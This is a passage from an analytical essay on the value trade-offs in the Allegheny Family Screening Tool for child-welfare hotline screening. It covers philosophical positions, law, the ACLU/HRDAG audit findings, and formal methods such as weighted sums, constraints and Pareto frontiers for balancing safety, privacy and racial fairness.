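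Dare and Gambrill could answer that a much better model would outperform the old one at any threshold. Some models do, and as far as accuracy goes, an agency then has good reason to prefer them. But it still has to choose a threshold, and the errors are in predicting removal, which isn't the same as danger. Accuracy can also conflict with privacy. A tool that used parents' therapy notes might predict better, and if it did, someone who put accuracy first would have to use it. Dare and Gambrill don't go that far, since part of their case for the AFST is that it uses only records that a diligent call screener could already have consulted.

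Other passages of the review put results ahead of accuracy. Dare and Gambrill say that whether the AFST is ethical depends largely on whether its benefits outweigh its costs, and they ask what good it does to diagnose more asthma without an effective treatment. They want the response to a high score to be supportive rather than punitive, and as unintrusive as possible. They also cite this response to address concerns about racial bias in the records. They argue that biased arrest data may lead police to stop the same people again, whereas a high AFST score leads to a home visit that can establish the real risk and offer help.

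The county's reply makes this harder to accept because it defines the intervention after a high score as the investigation itself, which many parents would not regard as help. The county also treats consent and privacy as settled because it already holds the data and the same staff will see it. The reviewers were more cautious and had asked for protocols on using information about relatives who were not the main concern of a call.

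The county also did not put accuracy first in its own rules. Under its 2017 policy, the score was never to override a worker's clinical judgement about investigating. If accuracy came first, and the tool was more accurate than the staff, the score should have overridden their judgement.

### Weighing every case

The remaining position is that several values matter and none always takes priority. Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* is the classic statement of value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values that don't reduce to one. Berlin argues that people face choices between "ends equally ultimate", and that pursuing some inevitably means sacrificing others. He rejects the belief that a single formula could reconcile all human aims, and thinks this belief has helped tyrants justify cruelty.

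Rawls does not rule out theories that list several principles and leave people to balance them by intuition, but he finds them unsatisfying. He calls such a theory "half a conception" of justice, because people who balance the same principles differently have no further argument to offer each other. He also warns that people tend to favour the principles that serve their own interests. In his example, skilled workers think wages should reward skill, while less skilled workers think wages should reflect need. In child welfare, an official who will be blamed for a child's death and a parent who fears a removal may weigh the same report very differently.

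A pluralist can answer that balancing need not be arbitrary. Rawls himself shows that a consistent person's judgements can be drawn as curves, each joining combinations of two values that the person regards as equally good. The curves describe the trade-offs but don't justify them. *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* proposes "Key Ethics Indicators", which are meant to show decision-makers how well an algorithm matches their values, including welfare and autonomy as well as fairness.

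Pluralism doesn't require case-by-case decisions. A county can accept that safety, privacy and equality are all basic and still set a rule for trading them off, so that similar families get similar treatment. A screening tool needs such a rule because it applies the same weights to every report. Only the staff can weigh a case on its own facts, and they may do so inconsistently.

Berlin says that liberty must be weighed against equality, justice, happiness and security, but also that a free society needs limits that nobody may cross. His examples of crossing them include declaring people guilty without trial and ordering children to denounce their parents. A pluralist can therefore accept some rights as limits and weigh values within them.

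### Hard to compare, or impossible to compare

People often say that child safety and family life can't be compared, which could mean several things. Chang (2017) distinguishes them in *Hard Choices*. She calls two things incommensurable if no common unit measures both, and incomparable only if no ranking relation holds between them. Incommensurable things may still be easy to rank. No unit measures both a child's life and a family's undisturbed afternoon, but the life clearly matters more.

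A supervisor might have one investigator left for the day and two reports. One concerns a baby with a small chance of a fatal injury, the other a seven-year-old who is almost certainly neglected but in no immediate danger. The supervisor knows all the relevant facts and still can't say which child should get the visit. The children's claims to the visit may be equal. If they are, learning that the neglect is slightly worse than reported would settle the matter in favour of the seven-year-old. If the supervisor still can't choose after learning this, then neither claim was stronger and they were not equal.

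Philosophers disagree about what follows. Joseph Raz regards such options as incomparable. Chang thinks they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. A minority hold that, in every case, either one option is better or the two are equal, and that people don't know which. The table shows what each view implies, and its last two rows follow Chang.

| How the options relate | How to choose | What a tool can do |
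|---|---|---|
| One is better, but nobody knows which | Gather more facts or use the best estimate | Rank them and report the uncertainty |
| They are equal | Toss a coin | Give them the same score |
| They are on a par | Commit to one; a coin toss is not enough | Pass the choice to a person |
| They are incomparable | Choose arbitrarily, because reason gives no guidance | Produce an order, but not a correct one |

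Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that machines should recognise when options are on a par and refer those cases to people. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview, presents her view that in such cases "forcing a ranking is itself a kind of value distortion". She proposes that people instead commit to one option by putting themselves behind it. This makes sense for someone choosing a career, but it is less convincing for a supervisor, whose commitment affects somebody else's family. Raz's suggestion that wanting one option can make it rational to choose it is even less convincing here, since an investigator's wishes are no reason to visit one home before another.

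Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, explains why ordinary software can't identify such cases. A system that adds weighted objectives into one score treats every pair of options as either ranked or tied. A system that only removes options that are worse on some objective and better on none doesn't show which of the remaining options are equal and which are not.

Wang's example is the allocation of donated livers in the United States. Researchers simulated hundreds of rules, such as ranking patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Once the penalty is set, the rule can rank every patient. But a small penalty sends more organs to the sickest patients, even if they are far away, while a large one reduces transport time and the risk to the organ. The researchers could discard rules that were worse in every respect, but they left the choice among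 the rest to policymakers.

The AFST likewise ranks every child easily, because it compares them only on the probability of removal. The comparison becomes hard when the county treats that ranking as showing who should be investigated. Leaving middle scores to staff doesn't separate out the hard choices either. A case that scores 10 can be straightforward, while a case that scores 19 can be one where an investigation would protect the child from her father but destroy her mother's fragile recovery. If those values are on a par, better data won't reveal the right answer. A county can still adopt a ranking, but it should present it as a decision it could have made differently.

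### Which position fits the law

Child welfare law doesn't always put safety before every other value. Article 3 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. The UN committee interprets this as giving the child's interests high priority and more weight than other interests, but it still tells officials to weigh the rights of everyone concerned when they conflict. The standard is higher in adoption, where the child's interests are "the paramount consideration".

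Besides safety, a child's best interests include the child's views, identity and family relationships, and the committee insists that no right in the Convention ranks above another. Under Article 9, as quoted in *Children's Rights*, authorities may separate a child from parents against the parents' will only when the child's best interests require it, and a court must be able to review the decision. The committee calls separation a last resort and rules out poverty as a justification. The United States has signed the Convention but never ratified it, so these provisions don't bind Allegheny County.

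American constitutional law gives more weight to the family. In an essay for Laris's *Child Welfare's Legitimacy Crisis* (2026), Jill Duerr Berrick discusses Supreme Court decisions from *Meyer v. Nebraska* in 1923 to *Troxel v. Granville* in 2000 that treat raising one's children as a fundamental right. She concludes that the state must meet a high bar before it intrudes. These decisions, together with the standard of proof in *Santosky*, come close to treating family rights as limits, at least where the state wants to end them.

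Pennsylvania law requires every CPS report to the hotline to be investigated, starting within 24 hours. These reports made up 17 percent of Allegheny's total in 2015. For the rest, the county may weigh the values as it sees fit. Existing law is therefore closest to Berlin's combination of weighing and fixed limits, with a few definite safety duties added.

The other positions would require changes. Giving safety strict priority would end the county's discretion to screen out GPS reports and remove the need for strong proof before a court breaks up a family. If legislators extended family rights to require similar proof before an investigation, most neglect reports would not be investigated. Under maximin, legislators would have to justify child welfare spending by its effect on the worst-off, which could move money from investigations to housing. An agency that put accuracy first would need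 access to any record that improved its predictions, including those that confidentiality laws now protect.

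## How design decisions settle which value wins

An agency may never decide how much child safety should count against family privacy or equal treatment, but the people who build its screening tool still settle this when they choose what the tool predicts, which records it uses and what staff do when a score is high. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that predictive tools reflect values much as human decisions do, because designing them involves trade-offs that affect people's lives, sometimes one group's more than another's.

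Philosophers disagree about how far the design of such algorithms depends on values. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that values are built into it. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks some arguments for this view are too quick, because engineers often prefer a method simply because it learns better from limited data. He still concludes that engineers can't act on such reasons without also making moral or political judgements. On either view, an agency has to look for the particular design choices that favoured one value over another.

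### The audit of the AFST

Auditors from the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit research organisation, looked for such choices in the AFST. The county gave them anonymised records of reports from 2010 to 2014 with about 800 variables (the developers report 451), data from three months of the tool's use in early 2021, and the weights of several versions of the model. They mostly studied the version in use in July 2021, an update of the second version. They retrained the model without certain variables, or grouped its scores differently, and compared the results with the original.

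The auditors used the developers' performance measures to show how much each design choice mattered, not to establish whether the tool is fair. They doubt that anyone can properly count the errors of a tool whose scores influence the outcome it predicts. They nonetheless conclude that tools like the AFST perpetuate racial bias, and their partners at HRDAG published an account of the work titled *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023). The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received no reply when they published.

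### What the tool predicts

The AFST predicts removal from home, although Allegheny County's current page refers to harm. An older county page more accurately describes a higher score as a greater chance of "future out-of-home placement".

The developers had a practical reason to predict removal instead of harm. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) quoted an explanation that the real worry was serious abuse and neglect, but "there's not a perfect predictor to predict for that". A removal produces a date and a court file, but much harm is never recorded. Data scientists in other fields make similar compromises. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) describes interviews with 15 of them in education and healthcare, who wanted a target to be valid but also simple, predictable, usable elsewhere and affordable. If a target proved too hard to predict, they might swap it for another. Choosing targets this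 way probably favours an agency's own decisions, since its records are likely to be better at predicting what its staff will do than what will happen inside a home.

Whether a tool predicts removal or harm affects children's safety. Suppose the county has two reports and only one free investigator. One child has a 40 percent chance of removal, mainly because her family keeps losing its housing, and a 2 percent chance of serious injury. The other has a 15 percent chance of removal and an 8 percent chance of serious injury, because his mother's new partner is violent but has no local record. A tool that predicts removal ranks the girl first, even though a tool that predicted injury would rank the boy first. A screener who believes the score measures harm has no reason to question the ranking.

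It also affects equality. If courts remove children more readily from one racial group, the tool steers more investigations towards that group. Those investigations can lead to more removals, which may enter the data used for the tool's next version.

Public servants outside the United States have also noticed this problem. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people who built or managed predictive models for governments in five wealthy countries. A modeller in a justice ministry said the team wanted to predict offending but could measure only convictions. The team left race out of its model partly because courts might convict some groups more readily, in which case the model would learn to predict convictions by race.

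Allegheny's developers looked beyond removals and checked the scores against hospital records of injuries, according to the 2019 Allegheny County report on the second version. This kind of check can show whether children with high scores are injured more often, which is a better test of safety than the court's decisions. It can't show much about neglect, which most of the maltreatment reports allege and which often causes no injury that a hospital would treat. It would support a claim about equality only if children with the same score had the same injury rate in every racial group.

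### Which records it uses

The county adopted the AFST partly to "make decisions based on as much information as possible", according to a 2018 evaluation that the ACLU auditors quote. This aim puts safety and accuracy ahead of privacy. It also treats families unequally, because the county's information comes from public services. The county has a behavioural health record for a mother who gets treatment for depression through a county programme, but probably not for one who pays a private therapist.

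The version the auditors studied used three behavioural health variables. Among people who matched on every other variable, those whose report named an alleged perpetrator with a behavioural health record scored 0 to 3 points higher. Three points can raise a child's score from 15 to 18, the cut-off for high risk. Robin Frank, a family lawyer in Pittsburgh, complained to the US Justice Department about the tool on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability whose daughter was in foster care, according to WESA (2023). A county spokesman said the agency had not heard from the Justice Department.

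Records can also contain the opinions of the officials who wrote them. Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, studied a risk questionnaire from Washington State that more than 30 states have adopted and that developers have reused in more complex algorithms. They compared caseworkers' ratings with the same caseworkers' notes in a dataset of 2,000 cases. In 31.5 percent of the cases where the notes described an unsafe home, the caseworker had rated that item "no risk". In a model that Saxena and colleagues fitted to the ratings, the parent's cooperation with the agency was the strongest predictor of overall risk. Each step towards a worse cooperation rating raised the odds of a high-risk classification by about 52 percent.

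Caseworkers rated both cooperation and overall risk, so this finding is better evidence of how they judge parents than of what endangers children. That is a good reason not to train a tool on such ratings. A father who refuses to let an investigator in may be exercising a legal right, but the tool would rate him as a higher risk for it.

Agencies also find more of what they look for. A police modeller told Veale and colleagues about a human trafficking model that began to predict trafficking only at car washes. Someone in the intelligence unit had looked into car washes after a tip, so the recorded cases came from there.

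### Variables that mark a family permanently

Some of the AFST's variables record whether a person has ever had contact with a public system. A father who spent one night in the county jail 15 years ago will always be flagged, even if prosecutors dropped the charge. The ACLU auditors call these "ever-in" variables and object that families can do nothing to change them. The table gives the share of reported households with at least one such flag. It counts a household as Black if the records list anyone on the report as Black, as the county does.

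| Someone in the household has ever | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| been on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| been in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| been eligible for certain public benefits | 97% | 80% |

To find out what these variables contribute, the auditors retrained the model without them and compared the area under the curve (AUC). When each removed child is paired with each child who stayed at home, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the removed child scores higher. The auditors' baseline model had an AUC of 0.739. Dropping either the juvenile probation data or the ever-in variables lowered it to 0.737, so the model put about two fewer of every 1,000 pairs in the right order. Dropping both groups and the behavioural health variables together lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

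The small loss makes it hard to defend these variables on grounds of safety. AUC averages over all pairs of children, though, so a variable might matter more for the few in the greatest danger. The developers or the county could test this, and the burden should be on them because the variables affect families. Without the probation data, the share of households with a probation record that the tool labels high-risk falls by more than 10 percent.

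Removing the ever-in variables does much less for racial equality. For reports listing five or more people, the tool recommends investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others, a gap of 17.4 points. Without those variables the gap is still 15.6 points, presumably because the remaining variables carry much of the same information. The better argument for removing them is that people's records should eventually stop counting against them. A county that wanted to keep some of the information could let it expire, as Texas and Maryland do by limiting how far back a Birth Match search may go.

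### Choosing among equally accurate models

The retrained models are an example of model multiplicity, in which several models predict about equally well but rank people differently. Because their accuracy is so similar, choosing among them has to depend on another value.

The AFST's developers had already made a choice of this kind. According to the auditors, they looked at the models whose AUC was within one standard error of the highest and chose the one with the strongest penalty on its weights, which generally leaves fewer variables in the model. They gave up a little accuracy for simplicity, and could have considered giving up a similar amount for a model that ignored juvenile probation. In *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2017) called their cut-off for keeping a variable in the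 first version "rather arbitrary" and explained that they had arrived at it by trial and error.

Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices matter when an agency can help or investigate only a fixed number of people. They take the most accurate model and every other model whose error is within a small margin of the lowest, then use each one to select the top candidates. The "ambiguity" is the share of people whose selection depends on which model the agency uses.

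They then apply the same idea to the choice of target. Suppose an agency has a separate prediction for each of three outcomes, all on a common scale. It can combine them into one score:

score = *a* × (prediction 1) + *b* × (prediction 2) + *c* × (prediction 3)

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* can't be negative and must add up to 1. Choosing a single target means giving it a weight of 1 and the others 0. Changing the weights changes who is selected, and accuracy tests can't identify the right weights, because each set defines a slightly different target to predict.

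Watson-Daniels and colleagues tested the choice of prediction target on data from a hospital programme that gives extra care to high-risk patients. The hospital had selected patients by predicted cost. Black patients tend to incur lower costs than white patients with the same needs, so the programme passed over Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it admitted. The researchers compared models that predicted total costs, avoidable costs or the number of active chronic illnesses. The selected patients' share of most outcomes varied by less than five percentage points between models, but the proportion of selected patients who were Black varied by more than ten.

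Ambiguity was at most slightly above 2 percent among models that predicted the same target, but nearly 5 percent across the three targets. This suggests that an agency should consider what to predict before it considers which model predicts it best. The figures come from one hospital's programme and from artificial records designed to resemble real ones, so the effect in child welfare could be larger or smaller.

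Allegheny County also combines targets in its Allegheny Housing Assessment, a tool that helps decide which homeless people get priority for housing. It adds the predicted chances of three events in the next 12 months: a stay in a mental health unit, a booking into jail, and four or more visits to an emergency room. Adding them without weights treats a jail booking as equal to a psychiatric admission. The choice of events also favours people whose distress brings them into contact with public services, so a sick man who avoids hospitals could rank below a healthier man who doesn't.

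Multiplicity lets an agency choose a model that treats groups more equally with little loss of accuracy. But it also makes individual decisions harder to justify, because a family may ask why it faces an investigation when an equally good model would not have selected it. Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest identifying the cases that every acceptable model selects. When they chose the top 10 percent of patients, more than half of those selected remained selected whatever the weights. An agency could act on the consistently selected cases with more confidence and have staff review the rest more closely.

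### One score for the whole household

Showing the screener only a household's highest score, or a single risk label, favours the safety of every child in the home over judging a family on the allegation itself. It also makes large households look riskier, because each additional child is another chance of a high score. About 15 percent of children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, the chance that at least one child in a household reached 18 would rise from 15 percent with one child to 39 percent with three and 56 percent with five. The real increase is smaller because siblings share parents and records.

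The ACLU auditors recalculated the scores under other rules. When they scored children individually, Black and non-Black children appeared in similar proportions at every score except 1 and 20. Under the county's household protocol, the tool labelled 33 percent of Black households high-risk and 20 percent of other households. Household size doesn't explain the gap, since Black households scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children.

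The county's documents contain a partial defence of the rule, in that they give a reason to consider every child on a report but not to reduce the children's scores to one number. Staff had to assess every child long before the AFST existed, and the developers described the labelling of particular children as alleged victims as "somewhat arbitrary". Showing only the alleged victim's score could therefore hide a sibling in danger. The county could instead show the screener each child's score. The screener would then see that an alarming label came from a teenager's probation record and not from anything about the girl in the call.

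### The cut-off and the default

The cut-off of 18 is based on children's rank rather than a set level of risk. Chouldechova and others who analysed the tool in 2018 called the division into 20 bands "not a principled decision", as the ACLU auditors note. The top three bands hold 15 percent of the children in the old test data, but being in that group does not show that a child's risk is high enough to justify an investigation. A cut-off by rank mainly helps the county use staff efficiently, because the county can predict how many reports will need an investigator, at least while today's families resemble those of 2010 to 2014.

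The county also decides what happens by default. Staff can depart from the low-risk default without special approval, but only a supervisor can override the high-risk one. It therefore takes more effort to leave a high-scoring family alone than to investigate a low-scoring one, so the defaults favour safety over freedom from intrusion.

This fits the purpose stated on the older Allegheny County page, the "singular goal of improving child safety". According to the page, before the AFST, staff screened out 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones. If "risk" there means the model's own estimate, these figures measure how often staff disagreed with the model, not how often they were wrong.

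Other agencies have attached weaker defaults to their scores. Veale and colleagues interviewed someone who ran a predictive policing project that showed officers several high-risk areas and let them pick, partly because officers resented being told what to do. A regional police department had a list of potential victims ranked by vulnerability, and its ethics committee advised staff to work down the list in order, though professional judgement could still override the ranking. The first approach gives officers more discretion, while the second makes similar people more likely to get similar treatment.

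### How developers measure success

The developers trained the AFST to maximise AUC, which measures how often a model ranks a removed child above a child who stayed at home. AUC gives no extra weight to rankings near the cut-off, where they could change a decision, and does not count missing a child as worse than investigating a safe family. Two models with the same AUC can therefore produce different numbers of missed children and needless investigations at the cut-off score of 18.

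The choice of whom to measure also affects the tool's measured performance. The developers generally reported results for individual children, although screeners act on households. The ACLU auditors tried six combinations of ways to group the scores and count the outcomes. The tool often did best when they measured individual children, as the developers had. It sometimes had a lower AUC, a higher false positive rate and larger racial gaps when they measured it in ways closer to how the county uses it.

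Even a separate AUC for each racial group can mislead, because it compares Black children only with other Black children, while the county ranks everyone on one scale. The auditors therefore also used a cross-group version, which compares removed children in one group with children in the other group who stayed at home. On that measure, the model performed significantly worse for Black people than for others. Like the ordinary AUC, the cross-group version still treats removal as the correct answer.

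Some measures mislead even the people in charge. A police modeller told Veale and colleagues about a system for predicting car accidents from 40 million records. Very few of the records involved a crash, so the system looked 100 percent accurate to senior managers. But when it predicted an accident, it was right one time in five. The modeller found that managers understood the result only when it was put that way.

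### How practitioners make these choices

Managers and clients often decided what kind of model their agency got. Staff at two tax agencies told Veale and colleagues that they could build complex models such as neural networks but often chose simpler ones, because coworkers trusted a tool more when they could follow its logic. A contractor who scored gang members for risk of knife crime began with 18,000 variables and ended with eight. The contractor and the police had agreed in advance to accept about 75 percent accuracy to keep the model easy to understand. Some clients, however, lost faith in a model that left out their favourite warning signs, regardless of how well it performed.

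Practitioners also made ethical decisions that no law required. One tax agency's lead modeller kept an informal list of variables to avoid, including age and location, although the law allowed both. The justice ministry's modeller excluded race even after a senior academic asked why the team wasn't using such a predictive variable. The knife-crime contractor built models with and without sensitive variables, showed the police how much accuracy each variable added, and let them decide. Allegheny could have made the same comparison for juvenile probation before adopting its model.

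Veale and colleagues interviewed people in late 2016, choosing them to cover a wide range of work rather than to be representative, so the accounts can't show how common any practice is. They relied on written notes because many agencies forbid recording. People describing their own work may also make it sound more careful than it was. The accounts suggest that at least some builders of these tools think about fairness, but much of that thinking depended on particular people, who often changed jobs. In one police department, a mother phoned whenever her child was out after 10 p.m., and the model of missing persons began to predict that children go missing at 10. The modeller sensibly deleted her from the data by hand, but a successor who didn't know to do this would have brought the false pattern back.

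## Representing several values in one system

An agency that wants to settle its trade-offs deliberately needs a way to build several values into one design. It can add the values together, set limits on some of them, rank them, or report them separately and let people judge. These methods can lead to different decisions even when everyone agrees on the facts.

The earlier example of two groups of 1,000 children shows this. Group A has 200 children in danger, and group B has 100. Policy P gives both groups the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR). Policy Q raises the threshold for group A until both groups have the same false positive rate (FPR). Policy R equalises the FPR by lowering the threshold for group B instead. Suppose the lower threshold finds 10 more of group B's endangered children.

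| | Endangered children missed | Needless flags | All flags | FPR gap | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 120 | 180 | 360 | 8.3 points | 0 |
| Q | 160 | 113 | 253 | 0 | 20 points |
| R | 110 | 255 | 445 | 0 | 10 points |

### Adding the values up

A weighted sum gives each bad result a price and adds up the total:

loss = *k* × missed children + needless flags + *g* × FPR gap in points

A needless flag adds 1 to the loss, a missed child adds *k*, and each point of the gap adds *g*. The agency chooses the policy with the lowest loss.

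If *g* is zero, only errors count. Moving from P to Q avoids 67 needless flags but misses 40 more children, so P is better if a missed child is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a needless flag. If a missed child counts as much as 5 needless flags, the errors total 780 under P and 913 under Q. For Q to be better, closing the 8.3-point gap would then have to count for more than 133, or about 16 per point, which means the county would have to regard one point of the gap as worse than three missed children.

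R's errors cost 805, so R is better than Q whatever the gap costs, and better than P once each point of the gap costs more than 3. A county that compared only P and Q would conclude that equal false positive rates add 133 to the cost of errors, but with R they add only 25.

The method assumes that the weights stay constant, so that the eighth point of the gap is as bad as the first. It also assumes that enough of one value can always make up for a loss of another. The formula gives no weight to anything it leaves out, including the gap in false negative rates. If the county weighted a point of each gap equally, neither Q nor R could score better than P, whatever the weight, because each widens the gap in false negative rates by more than it narrows the gap in false positive rates.

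The units can also mislead. With twice as many children in each group, both kinds of error would double but the gap would still be 8.3 points. The weight on the gap at which Q overtakes P would then rise from 16 to 32, even though nothing had changed for any family. Using averages per child instead of totals avoids this problem.

*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (Buijsman, 2023) discusses a proposal by Loi and Christen to include whole moral theories in the sum. Their method scores each algorithm on six principles, including utilitarianism and prioritarianism, and the user weights each score by the probability that the principle is true. Buijsman objects that there is no principled way to set the scores or the weights. He adds that choosing between moral theories may be harder than deciding, in a particular case, whether false positives matter more than false negatives.

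### Limiting one value

An agency can instead minimise one loss while keeping another below a limit:

minimise *k* × missed children + needless flags, provided that the FPR gap is at most *c*

With *k* at 5 and a limit of 10 points, the county chooses P. If the limit is 5 points, P exceeds it, and R is the better of the two remaining policies.

A limit is easy to write into a contract and easy to audit. It also suits resources that can run out. If investigators can handle only 400 cases, R is impossible, whatever its other merits.

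The weakness of a limit is that a gap just below it counts as harmless and a gap just above it as intolerable. With a limit of 8 points, P fails by a third of a point, and the county has to use R, which makes 75 more needless flags. With a limit of 9, P passes and the county has no reason to reduce the gap. A limit can also rule out all three policies, as would happen if the county allowed no more than 5 points for either gap.

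In *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of how stakeholders assess the fairness of AI systems, participants consistently set such limits tightly but disagreed on the figures. Some first asked for perfect equality and allowed a tolerance only when they considered what was practical.

A policy can meet a limit without helping the disadvantaged group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) identifies cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups much worse off. Policy Q may be such a case, because it satisfies any limit on the FPR gap by missing 40 more endangered children in group A.

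### The Pareto frontier

Before choosing weights or limits, an agency can remove every option that is dominated, meaning that another option is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. The remaining options form the Pareto frontier.

One option described earlier gave group B 75 extra needless flags without finding any more of its endangered children. It misses 120 children, makes 255 needless flags and has no FPR gap. R dominates it because R misses only 110 children and is equal on the other two measures. P, Q and R all stay on the frontier. But if the county adds the FNR gap to its values, the rejected option returns to the frontier, because it is the only one with no gap in either error rate. The frontier therefore depends on which values the agency includes.

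The frontier also becomes less useful as the list of values grows. If someone scored 1,000 designs at random on two unrelated values, about seven would be undominated on average. With five values, more than 150 would be. Buijsman makes the more basic objection that even with two values, the frontier runs from the most accurate system to the most equal one, and no calculation can determine which point on it to choose.

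A weighted sum can't reach every point on a frontier. Suppose a county has three models to choose from:

| | Children missed | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 100 | 10 points |
| Model 2 | 135 | 5 points |
| Model 3 | 160 | 0 |

None of the models dominates another. If a missed child has a weight of 1 and each point of the gap has a weight of *g*, model 2 beats model 1 only when *g* is above 7, and it beats model 3 only when *g* is below 5. No value of *g* satisfies both conditions, so a weighted sum never selects model 2, even though a county might reasonably want it as a compromise. Limiting the gap to 5 points does select it.

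On a graph, model 2 lies slightly on the worse side of a straight line between the other two models, whose midpoint is 130 missed children and a gap of 5 points. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "convex coverage set" for the options that rank best under some weighted sum. Software that searches for good designs by trying many weights will find only these options, and its users may never learn that others existed.

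The county could reach the halfway point by lottery, sending each report at random to model 1 or model 3. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) studied smoother lotteries, in which the chance of a favourable decision rises gradually with a person's score, and tested them on data about credit, hiring and hospital treatment. These lotteries often improved the trade-off when fairness meant equal average welfare for each group, but made little difference when it meant the welfare of the worst-off group.

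A lottery would be hard to defend to a family that was investigated when another family with the same score was not. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives deciding bail by coin flip as an example of randomisation that raises ethical concerns.

Their own study concerns a different weakness. Developers draw a frontier from past data, but decisions change the people they affect. Valdrighi and colleagues use a weighted sum of the form

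(1 − *λ*) × the decision-maker's loss + *λ* × unfairness

where *λ* runs from 0 to 1. They apply it to a lender. Lending to people just below the break-even point costs almost nothing at first, and those who repay come back with better credit scores. Under certain conditions, a lender that gave fairness little or no weight would have done at least as well with a higher weight, and so would the worst-off group, with at least one of them better off. Both policies were on the frontier before anyone used them, but afterwards one dominated the other. The researchers found the same pattern when they ran the model on American credit data.

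The lender's gain does not always benefit borrowers. If the lender counts only its errors, it can gain because people who would default become easier to identify and reject. In child welfare, a needless investigation adds an entry to a family's file, which may raise its next score, so a needless flag probably does more harm than a frontier drawn from old records would show.

### Thresholds that differ by group

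Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, studied the frontier between one measure of performance and one measure of fairness between groups when a designer may use any decision rule. They proved that every policy on the frontier uses a cut-off on the probability of the outcome, and that each group can have its own cut-off.

The agency's expected gain from flagging a family, compared with leaving it alone, changes linearly with the probability, and so does the family's own expected gain or loss. Any weighted combination of the two is also linear, so it can cross zero only once. The best rule for a group therefore flags everyone on one side of a single threshold. That threshold can differ between groups because the weight given to a family's gain or loss depends on how its group is faring.

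The rule usually flags everyone above the cut-off, but Wilms and Heitz show that it can instead flag everyone below it. Their example uses invented data that could describe a medical treatment. The provider gains 1 by treating a sick person and loses 0.5 by treating a healthy one, so if it ignored fairness it would treat everyone whose chance of being sick is at least a third. Patients gain 1 if they are sick and lose 1 if they are healthy. Fairness means that both groups have the same average gain.

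If the provider wants to keep the difference in average gain between the two groups below 0.18, its best policy is to treat people above a cut-off in one group and people below a cut-off in the other. In the second group, the provider then turns away those most likely to need the treatment and accepts those whom the treatment will probably harm. This narrows the gap by lowering the better-off group's average gain.

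Such upper thresholds can appear when a decision helps some people and harms others. An investigation may protect a child in danger, but it burdens a safe family. A county that told its software to equalise the average benefit of investigations might get a policy that investigates low-risk families in one group and ignores high-risk ones. Nobody would approve this policy if they saw it written down, but Wilms and Heitz warn that a complex model could hide it. Equalising PPV can lead to upper thresholds, while measures that treat a flag as equally good or bad for everyone, such as the selection rate, lead only to ordinary ones.

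The theorem lets a county draw the frontier using only the distribution of risk within each group, which is easier to estimate than the risk of every family. An auditor could then measure how far an existing tool falls short of the frontier. But the theorem handles only one fairness measure at a time, so it doesn't cover a county that wants both false positive rates and false negative rates to be equal across groups. It also assumes that a given result is equally good or bad for every member of a group.

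Wilms and Heitz found that the best policies don't need lotteries when each group has its own cut-off. But Gupta and colleagues found some gains from lotteries in that situation, probably because they compared lotteries only with rules that select people above a cut-off.

If groups A and B are racial groups, these policies run into a legal problem. Under Q, the county would need stronger evidence of danger to investigate a Black family than a white one. American courts apply strict scrutiny when a public body classifies people by race, requiring the classification to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A white family could complain that the county would not have investigated a Black family with the same score, and a Black child hurt at home could complain that the county screened out a report it would have investigated for a white child.

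Discrimination law also gives agencies a reason to use a frontier. Wilms and Heitz note that a court may ask whether the decision-maker could have achieved its goal with less inequality, and that decision-makers have a legal duty to look for less discriminatory alternatives. An agency can use a frontier to answer the court's question directly. However, the alternatives on the frontier generally use different thresholds for different groups, which a court may regard as discrimination in itself.

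Removing race from the data doesn't avoid the difficulty. Wilms and Heitz examined an algorithm by Liu and Vicente that balances accuracy against equal selection rates. They ran it on American census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Although the algorithm had no access to the sensitive attribute, its decisions came close to applying a lower threshold to one group and a higher threshold to the other when it had to reduce the difference in selection rates. Other variables can reveal group membership well enough for this to happen. Wilms and Heitz ask whether the law should treat such a system as discriminatory too. If not, an agency could use an opaque model to do what it may not do in a written rule, and families would find the practice harder to challenge.

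A single threshold for everyone restricts the available trade-offs more under some definitions of fairness than others. Gupta and colleagues measured how much of the conceivable range of trade-offs each kind of policy covered, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Home Credit dataset on loan applicants, policies with a separate threshold for each group scored 0.94 when fairness meant equal average welfare, while policies with a shared threshold scored 0.01. When fairness meant the welfare of the worst-off group, the scores were 0.94 and 0.85. In hospital data on sepsis, separate and shared thresholds scored 0.98 and 0.16 for equal average welfare, and 0.95 and 0.89 for the welfare of the worst-off group. An agency that can't use racial thresholds may therefore lose few options if it wants to help the worst-off group, but many if it wants to equalise average welfare across groups.

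### Welfare functions over groups

Under the FPR gap, needless flags in group A count as a problem only if group B has fewer of them. A welfare function instead measures how well each group does and combines the results according to a theory of justice. The table measures each group's loss by its errors, again giving a missed child a weight of 5.

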